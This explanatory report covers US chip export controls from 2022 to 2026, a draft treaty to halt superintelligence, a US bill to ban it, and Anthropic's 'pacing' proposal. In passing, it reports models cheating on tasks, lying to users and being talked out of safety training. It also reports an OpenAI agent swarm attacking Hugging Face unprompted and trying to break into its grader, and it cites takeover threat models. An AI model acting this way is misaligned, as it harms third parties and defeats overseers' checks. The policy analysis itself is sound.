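# International oversight of advanced AI, and when to apply, trade or lift chip export controls

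## Background: AI chips, export controls and international oversight

Under international oversight of advanced AI, governments would jointly set rules for the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, and check that everyone follows them. Proposals range from a forum that would publish safety standards to a treaty that would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. No binding agreement of this kind exists. As of early December 2026, the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading systems, have a dialogue on AI and plan to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Neither has accepted any obligation to the other about how it develops AI.

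Since October 2022, the United States has used its own export controls to stop China from getting the best AI chips. These controls forbid companies to send listed goods or technology abroad without a government licence. People who want an international agreement disagree about what to do with the controls. Some would tighten them until the American lead is secure and only then negotiate. Others would include them in the treaty, offer chips to states that accept inspection, or leave the controls out of the talks to keep the talks from collapsing.

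### Why proposals reach for chips

A developer trains a model by running a vast number of calculations over text, images and other data. Researchers usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and call the computing power that performs them compute. Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone with access to the file can copy it, and an inspector cannot prove that no other copy exists. Training code is just as easy to copy, and people can carry the ideas behind it in their heads.

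Chips are more like ordinary goods, because a factory has to make each one and somebody has to ship it. An inspector can tag, seal and later find an H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip commonly used as a yardstick in this field. Frontier training takes tens of thousands of such chips or more, working together in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. It is easy to hide a suitcase of chips but not a data centre of this size.

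The chips also depend on a small number of companies. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the AI chips on the world market. Its American rival AMD designs others, Google designs its own, and Huawei leads the Chinese designers. Nvidia has no chip factory and relies on TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, which produces the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) in Taiwan, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The fast memory beside the processor comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, while Japanese and American firms supply much of the other factory equipment. Chinese factories also make AI chips, but with older printing machines.

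US export law also applies to parts of this supply chain well outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, it covers a chip made in a foreign factory if US technology went into making it. But the United States still depends on its allies. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that if US restrictions also applied to Japan and the Netherlands, they might refuse further limits on chipmaking equipment or undo existing ones, and that Chinese chipmakers could then catch up quickly. An oversight regime based on chips therefore needs several governments to take part from the start, whatever its legal form.

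Chips are an input to AI development, so counting them measures only indirectly what the resulting models can do. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same hardware. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can pass on abilities without the chips originally used to develop them. These are serious weaknesses, but nobody has found another input to frontier AI that is as easy to count, and working rules already exist for chips, but not for data or talent.

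### What an international body could do

Calls for "an IAEA for AI" often leave open what the organisation would do. It could take on one of several jobs without the rest. It could write technical standards, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities or protect its weights from theft. It could inspect data centres, in person or through monitoring equipment, and compare the findings with what operators declared. A stronger body would license training runs, so that developers would need its permission to begin any run above a set number of FLOP. It could share benefits by providing chips, access to models, or money and training to states that lack them. Somebody would also have to enforce the rules, which means deciding that a party has broken them and penalising it. Governments would give up little by adopting standards, but under licensing they would have to let outsiders veto the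 plans of their most valuable companies, and few proposals explain how a great power would come to accept that.

Several institutions in the nuclear regime do versions of most of these jobs, and proposals for AI often borrow from them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, sets out the political bargain. Five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons and promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The other parties renounce nuclear weapons, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty lets a party withdraw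 on three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

These checks are called safeguards. Each party without nuclear weapons signs an agreement with the IAEA, declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with the stock, weigh and sample material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium), early enough for other states to react. For decades inspectors looked mainly at sites the state had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental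 samples to look for undeclared work. When the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers each have a veto.

The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded eleven years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and stricter inspections came almost thirty years after the treaty. Countries also restricted nuclear supplies throughout this period. Article III of the treaty bars its parties from providing nuclear material, or the special equipment to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. After India tested a device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. A government that wanted a reactor therefore had a reason to let inspectors in. Export controls and international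 inspection supported each other in the nuclear case, and the same is at least possible with chips.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect in other ways too. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is roughly fixed, while the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. The same chip can rank advertisements or train a dangerous model, so an inspector has to learn what it computed as well as where it is. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also gave five states privileges that it denied to all others, and a similar split would be hard to propose now to governments that expect AI to decide their economic future.

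### US chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export rules, issued the original chip controls on 7 October 2022. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022), they cover advanced chips, computers that contain them, certain chipmaking equipment, exports for use in supercomputers, and help from American citizens and companies with chip production in China. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, explained that the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". People still disagree about whether to keep that lead for its own sake or trade it in negotiations, and the 2022 rules did not settle the question.

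The controls covered a chip only if it combined high performance with fast links to other chips, so within months Nvidia was selling China versions with slower links. On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, in effect computing power per unit of chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports. The revision also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to block shipments through intermediaries, and it covered more chipmaking equipment, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also required a licence for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, a phrase that caused problems three years later.

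In its final days the Biden administration tried to cover the whole world at once. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the chip controls and added a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Its main device was a ranking of countries, which Carnegie Endowment sets out in detail. A small group of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Arms-embargoed countries, China and Russia among them, remained shut out. Everyone else fell into a large middle group with these limits:

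- A company could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
- A country could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, and twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington.
- Large cloud companies with trusted status could exceed the caps, but could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

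The Carnegie Endowment describes the rule as a compromise between three aims: controlling the technology, promoting American products, and gaining leverage over other governments. The clearest case of leverage was the offer to double a country's cap in return for a political commitment. In May 2025, the month companies were due to begin complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

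The US then loosened its controls on China itself. BIS had applied a presumption of denial to applications to export advanced chips to China, which in practice meant refusing them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, moved some of these chips to case-by-case review. The most powerful chips that qualify are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Mondaq (2026). Nvidia also wanted to sell China its newer Blackwell chips, but the administration did not agree.

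An exporter must show that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers or use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. The text in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what customers in the United States receive. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are shipped.

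This last condition makes the 25 per cent tariff possible. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and could send them straight to China, but the testing requirement routes them through the United States, where they count as imports. A presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026 imposes the tariff on these imports. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips are routed this way. The proclamation defines the chips by technical ranges narrow enough to fit particular models. It exempts chips that stay for use in American data centres, research, repairs, startups or public services, so the tariff is in effect a levy on sales abroad.

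Few chips are now sold to China under licence. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November 2026 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Kress gave no reason. Beijing had already restricted H200 imports.

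### The November 2026 rule on remote access

All of these rules restricted where a chip could go, but did much less to restrict who could use it once it was there. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore, and a rental industry grew to serve that demand. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations. It changed that position in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The document uses the term "Super Intelligence" chips for the same AI chips because a presidential order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government usage.

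The central provision now requires a seller of advanced chips or servers to get a licence if it knows that the goods are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, of which China is the one that matters commercially. A server maker with an order from an operator in Norway, for example, has to ask for the operator's customer checks, including whether any of the customers ultimately have Chinese owners. If the operator will not or cannot answer, the law presumes that the seller knows the data centre serves such companies above the threshold, and the seller must resolve the doubt before it ships. If the operator does serve Chinese companies above the threshold, the seller applies for a licence and BIS decides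 case by case.

An operator that begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence even for chips it installed years ago, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers indirect service, such as renting chips to a customer from a third country that uses them to train a model for a Chinese company. Operators that were already providing such service have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt if the arrangement is reported to BIS.

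The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the score by which US rules rank chips. To find a chip's TPP, one takes its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations in trillions per second, doubles it, because each such operation is a multiplication and an addition, and multiplies by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 working on 8-bit numbers performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second with the doubling already included, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it runs half as fast, so the score is the same. The threshold in H100s is then

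12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758,

or about 760 chips, which is 95 servers of eight. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the figures for other chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

At the threshold, a cluster of 758 H100s running 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of peak speed would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same cluster would take a little over a year to perform. Frontier developers use far more, so the threshold covers projects well below the frontier. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)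 calls it notably low; the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power in a year without a licence. But the threshold applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres that pool their work. A Chinese company that spread small, unrelated jobs over several unconnected operators might stay under it everywhere. If the operators networked their sites to carry one large training run, the sites would count together.

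The rule's text also does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in a data centre in the United States, because those chips have not been exported.

A separate provision now requires sellers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS regards as likely places for diversion to China. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting colleagues. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. The provision raises the number of countries subject to a licence requirement from about 40 to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) shows that an applicant's chances differ a good deal by destination. For China, BIS reviews certain lower-performance chips case by case and presumes that it will refuse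 the rest. For the United Arab Emirates, it presumes that it will approve applications.

Chinese companies could also design a chip themselves and pay a foreign factory to make it. BIS already presumed that a logic chip from an advanced production line was a controlled data-centre chip unless the factory could show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways a factory can do so when the designer comes from China, another country of concern or one of the five newly listed countries. It also requires factories and packaging companies everywhere to get a licence before they transfer a controlled chip whose designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized". A designer becomes approved by applying to BIS and passing a review. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), only designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in certain groups of favoured countries can be authorized.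 Israel is not among them, so Israeli designers without prior approval face immediate disruption.

It is unclear whether all of this would survive a lawsuit. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale reads that history as a sign that BIS thought the existing statute insufficient. BIS has also announced that the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered data centres in which a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power, and it invites companies that read them otherwise to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions about past deployments contestable. There are also signs of disagreement inside the government. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by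 and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual way for an agency to describe its own regulation. The controls have changed direction at least twice in two years, so a foreign government that is considering trading something for relief from them, or building a treaty on them, has to ask how long they will keep their present form.

### Possible orders of events

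Much of the disagreement about controls and agreements is over which should come first and what must happen before the next step. One view is that the United States and its allies should first restrict chips to lengthen their lead, and hold serious talks with China much later, from a position of strength. They would ease the controls last, if at all. This approach depends on whether controls give the United States and its allies more time, and whether they use it.

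Controls can also be an interim measure. Governments would keep them in place while they negotiated limits and developed verification, the methods each side would use to check the other's compliance. The agreed limits would then replace the controls. The timing is difficult because Washington would presumably want to see inspections working before it eased any controls, and Beijing would want relief before it opened its data centres. Such a plan therefore depends on specifying what would trigger the switch.

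In a third arrangement, the export controls are part of the agreement. Parties to a treaty halting the most dangerous work would jointly track chips and deny them to anyone outside the treaty. A treaty built on incentives would instead let states buy chips if they accepted inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does a little of both, and the doubled cap in the AI Diffusion Rule was a small step towards the second kind.

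Negotiators could also leave chips out of the talks. They would work on incident channels, shared tests and monitoring tools, and let each country set its own export policy, on the theory that a trade dispute would make the talks collapse. China's government wants an international body open to all states and an end to restrictions on technology. Opponents of any global regime would judge the controls purely as national policy, rather than as a step toward an agreement.

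US practice in December 2026 does not match any of these orders well. The United States tightened its controls in November, during a dialogue with China. Its standards for reviewing sales to China cover the power of the chip and the security of the transaction, and include no concession in return for a promise about how China develops AI.

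## A treaty to halt the most advanced AI, with chip controls inside it

Some people who work on AI risk expect superintelligence to kill everyone, whichever country builds it. They want governments to agree on a halt before anyone competes for the lead. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for some twenty years. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Members could buy AI chips from one another, with an international body tracking every sale, but would normally not sell any to non-members.

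### Why stop before anyone wins

Developers train a modern AI model with an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of weights or more until the outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably read the resulting model's goals from its weights or put chosen goals in, so alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend, remains unsolved. Scher and colleagues point to failures at much easier tasks: users still talk models out of their safety training, and models cheat on assignments and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. People can correct such failures while models are weak, but they may not get the chance with a system that can outplan them.

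If this is right, a lead in the race protects nobody, because the leading country just meets the danger first. A lead would help only if that country used the time for safety work, and it wouldn't have much time. The authors estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together and everyone else carried on, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Solving alignment could take decades, so the halt has to cover every country.

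A chance of extinction of around 10 per cent, the figure many experts give, is enough for the argument, because governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, but he favours pacing, which means slowing the advance of AI without stopping it. The disagreement is therefore less about the size of the risk than about whether a careful developer in the lead could reduce it.

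Waiting to stop until the danger is plain is risky, because nobody can predict at what scale of training a dangerous ability will appear. Waiting also makes a halt harder to enforce. While governments wait, chips spread to more places, and states may start to build secret facilities. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control inference (the running of a finished model) as well as training, which means watching far more of what data centres do.

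Support for a halt extends well beyond the institute. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025 with tens of thousands of signatures. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited unless the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control.

### The limits in the draft treaty

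Article I commits each party not to build superintelligence or allow work that brings it materially closer. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI so far above human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

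Article III gives power to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus. It appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which runs the inspections, and either member can veto that body's decisions. Other countries may recommend amendments, but only the Council can adopt them. Scher and colleagues defend this design as realistic and quick, and they leave room for more Council members. But it would be more unequal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because two governments could rewrite everyone else's obligations. Taiwan, home to TSMC, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

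Articles II, IV and V set the numerical limits:

| Activity | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Parties prohibit it |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) | More than 10²³ FLOP | Parties prohibit it |
| Training run | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Group of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents (253,440 TPP) | The owner must keep it in a declared, monitored facility |

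The authors call these numbers best guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can tell that before training it, so they limit compute instead. Their ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Between 50 and 100 models that existed by mid-2025 were trained with more compute than that, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, since many of the weights are public and nobody can recall them. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty would count as post-training, which has a lower ceiling. The technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes it judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

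The chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed perform

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

At that rate, sixteen H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore enter the monitored range, but would need years to complete a forbidden run. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists, but it is severe for companies. The threshold in the US remote-access rule of November 2026 is 47 times higher, and a cluster of that size, running at the same rate per chip, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two weeks.

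Parties would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely. If inspectors could not tell what the chips in a building were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Whether inspectors could detect a forbidden run is a separate, difficult question.

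### Chip trade, research and states outside

Article VI sets a presumption of approval for exports of AI chips between members, and the technical body tracks each new chip from the factory to a declared facility. If China joined, the United States could no longer routinely block AI chip sales to it. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines, because a state could join, build factories and then leave. Each transfer of these machines needs the Council's consensus, so the United States would keep a veto over machines for China. Read literally, the article would also give China a veto over machines for factories in Arizona or South Korea. The Council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips.

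Limits on hardware would not stay effective for long if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty begins would take less than 10²² FLOP, the level below which nobody monitors training, after a little over four years. A single invention can also cause a large drop at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

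Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run over many small sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would decide which of this research the parties must ban and which they need only monitor. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they work, and auditors would work inside high-risk organisations. The authors think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

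The draft concentrates on training because it assumes that, as of August 2025, running existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption is less plausible now. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was being used in the research, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports. By the draft's reasoning, a treaty signed now would probably have to control the running of models (inference) too. The draft warns that such controls would be more invasive and that delay could make the whole scheme unworkable.

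If a state stayed out, members would by default deny it exports of AI chips and the machines that make them. They would need the technical body's authorisation to sell it other chips made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, a standard that factories reached around 2011. Outsiders could still rent computing power in members' monitored data centres, though members could stop that too. These restrictions give states a reason to join, since members keep the right to make and own chips. If credible evidence showed that anyone, member or not, was building superintelligence, they would also face the threat of sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Article XII permits these actions and commits other parties not to treat them as aggression. Other writers propose sabotage as a deterrent without any treaty.

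To leave the treaty, a state would have to give twelve months' notice, four times as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, and during that time hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and its chipmaking machines. But a great power might keep its chips anyway, and North Korea accepted years of sanctions after it left the nuclear treaty. The commentary suggests stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters.

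### From today's controls to the treaty

Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign the treaty. They list measures that governments could begin at once, and separately sketch six stages by which talks might lead to the treaty. They present these stages as hypothetical and do not recommend them as a plan.

The immediate measures are mostly national. Governments would find out where AI chips are and how smugglers move them, and would pay for hardware that can report a chip's location and the kind of work it does. AI companies would tell officials in confidence about important advances. The immediate trade measures are all restrictive. Governments would keep advanced chip production in a small group of countries, coordinate controls so that groups of concern cannot easily get chips or know-how, and update the rules as the technology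 changes. The United States would set up hotlines with China and agree with it on how to test whether openly released models can help with weapons of mass destruction.

Stage one begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Both countries would start tracking chips and publish limited figures that later inspectors could compare with their own findings. In stage two they would open secure lines between senior officials, give notice of large training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centres. The incident channel that the two governments now plan would fit in this stage. Other countries could then join by using the same reporting forms.

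Negotiators would work out the binding limits in stage three, while technicians tested ways to check what chips are doing. If that work succeeded, the treaty could take effect in stage four. In stage five, the world would use the halt to solve alignment and prepare for unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. In stage six, it would build superintelligence safely.

Chip tracking is the only trade measure in the stages before the treaty, and the freer trade of Article VI begins only in stage four. China would therefore disclose its data centres and take part in trial inspections while the American controls stayed in force. Beijing might accept that if its leaders came to fear superintelligence as the authors do. If they did not, China would wait a long time for relief while the United States also tried to keep advanced chip production in few hands. The plan needs either China's leaders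 to change their minds or some smaller exchange before stage four.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, the week of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

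The bill's definition of superintelligence is wider than the treaty's. It covers an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, as well as one able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to the sponsors' press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill also bans "precursor" abilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists help with designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deception of humans and self-modification. As Reason reads the text, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six such traits, the first being the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason objects that the sponsors attribute this ability to today's models, so the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already build. The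 sponsors would probably accept some of that, since they want an immediate pause. But a developer often cannot know before training whether a model will have a forbidden trait, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. The draft treaty avoids this problem by counting FLOP.

The bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. The sponsors describe export controls as a way to deny chips, and do not mention supplying them to countries that accept a ban. Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, came closer to an exchange, because it would have barred advanced chip exports to countries without laws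 against AI's dangers, and a government could have regained access by passing such laws.

The American pause would not depend on any other country's agreement, whereas the treaty would bind the United States and China together. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy, argues that a US ban would give China a strategic advantage and leave the underlying risks in place. The treaty paper's six-month estimate supports at least part of this objection. Sanders responds that someone racing towards a cliff should brake, and he has urged President Trump to negotiate limits with Xi. Trump told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles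 Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although employees of several leading AI companies endorsed it.

### Costs and objections

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up useful AI abilities, end the American technological lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and cost industry and investors money. It would also open some routes to authoritarian rule, but they consider it better than an AI race.

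A halt could mean losing very large benefits. ITIF argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The treaty's drafters reply that people would keep today's models and could go on developing specialised ones. This only partly answers the objection, because a halt would still delay any cure that needed a more capable general system, and some patients would die waiting. The drafters accept this loss because extinction would end every later benefit too. A reader who puts the risk at one in a thousand, or who thinks better defences could contain it, may reasonably disagree. On defences, the drafters answer that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, will stay cheaper to carry out than to stop.

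Surveillance is a harder problem for them, since the treaty would have governments monitor what researchers work on as well as machines, and punish some lines of inquiry. They reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave between one and ten people with unrivalled power. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control. The precedents show that such powers can exist, but they won't reassure anyone who already objects to such powers. The multilateral control is also an awkward safeguard, because China's government would be one of the two in charge of it.

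Critics also ask when the halt would end. The treaty has unlimited duration, but the paper suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions: an alignment field with years of success, established agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single, cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions has a measurable threshold like those for chips and training runs. The paper answers that nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, and governments could always end a long halt early.

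Some would shorten the halt by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because any system capable enough to solve the problem may already be too dangerous to trust. But if they are right, researchers would have to make most of the progress with models no more capable than the treaty allows, and it is unclear how they would recognise a solution without building the more capable systems it was meant for. Even if they found a convincing solution, the Council would still have to agree to lift the limits, and either the United States or China could refuse.

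## A democratic lead first, negotiation with China second

Dario Amodei shares the treaty drafters' fear that people could lose control of AI, but he opposes a halt. His company, Anthropic, develops the Claude models and is among the leaders of the race he wants to slow. He thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China. He therefore wants them to tighten chip controls now to extend their lead, use part of it to work on safety, and negotiate with Beijing from a stronger position.

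In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that time to make its own systems safe. He admitted that the approach "may be futile". At Davos in January 2026, he said companies could not slow down because of "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", as Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reports. He compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

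### Amodei's three steps

Two developments in the summer of 2026 persuaded Amodei that it was time to slow down. Companies were increasingly using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked, and had tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He saw little sense in a pause in 2023, because models were then so weak that researchers could learn almost nothing about these dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He calls his policy "pacing the frontier", the slogan of an open letter that AI company employees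 published in July.

The plan has three steps, which Amodei says governments and companies need not take in strict order. In the first, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Some bank supervisors already work alongside bank staff in this way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic committed to this step at once and OpenAI followed, but that the companies have since given evaluators less than full access, partly to protect their intellectual property. That is a bad sign for the rest of the plan, because Amodei relies on evaluators to verify any promise to slow down. Companies would probably show inspectors from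 a rival country even less than they show evaluators they invited in.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law, so Amodei wants the US government to grant a waiver. He also wants it to protect the American lead, since Chinese projects could pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than the size of that lead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists the measures he proposes: no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking machines to China, action against smuggling and remote access, and better security to stop the theft of model weights. Amodei believes these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years. In TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he calls the lead "breathing room" and also asks for penalties for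 distillation.

Protecting model weights from theft matters as much as controlling chips. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. If so, it could have the newest American models without training them, and the lead would shrink to the time it took to copy the weights and find enough chips to run them.

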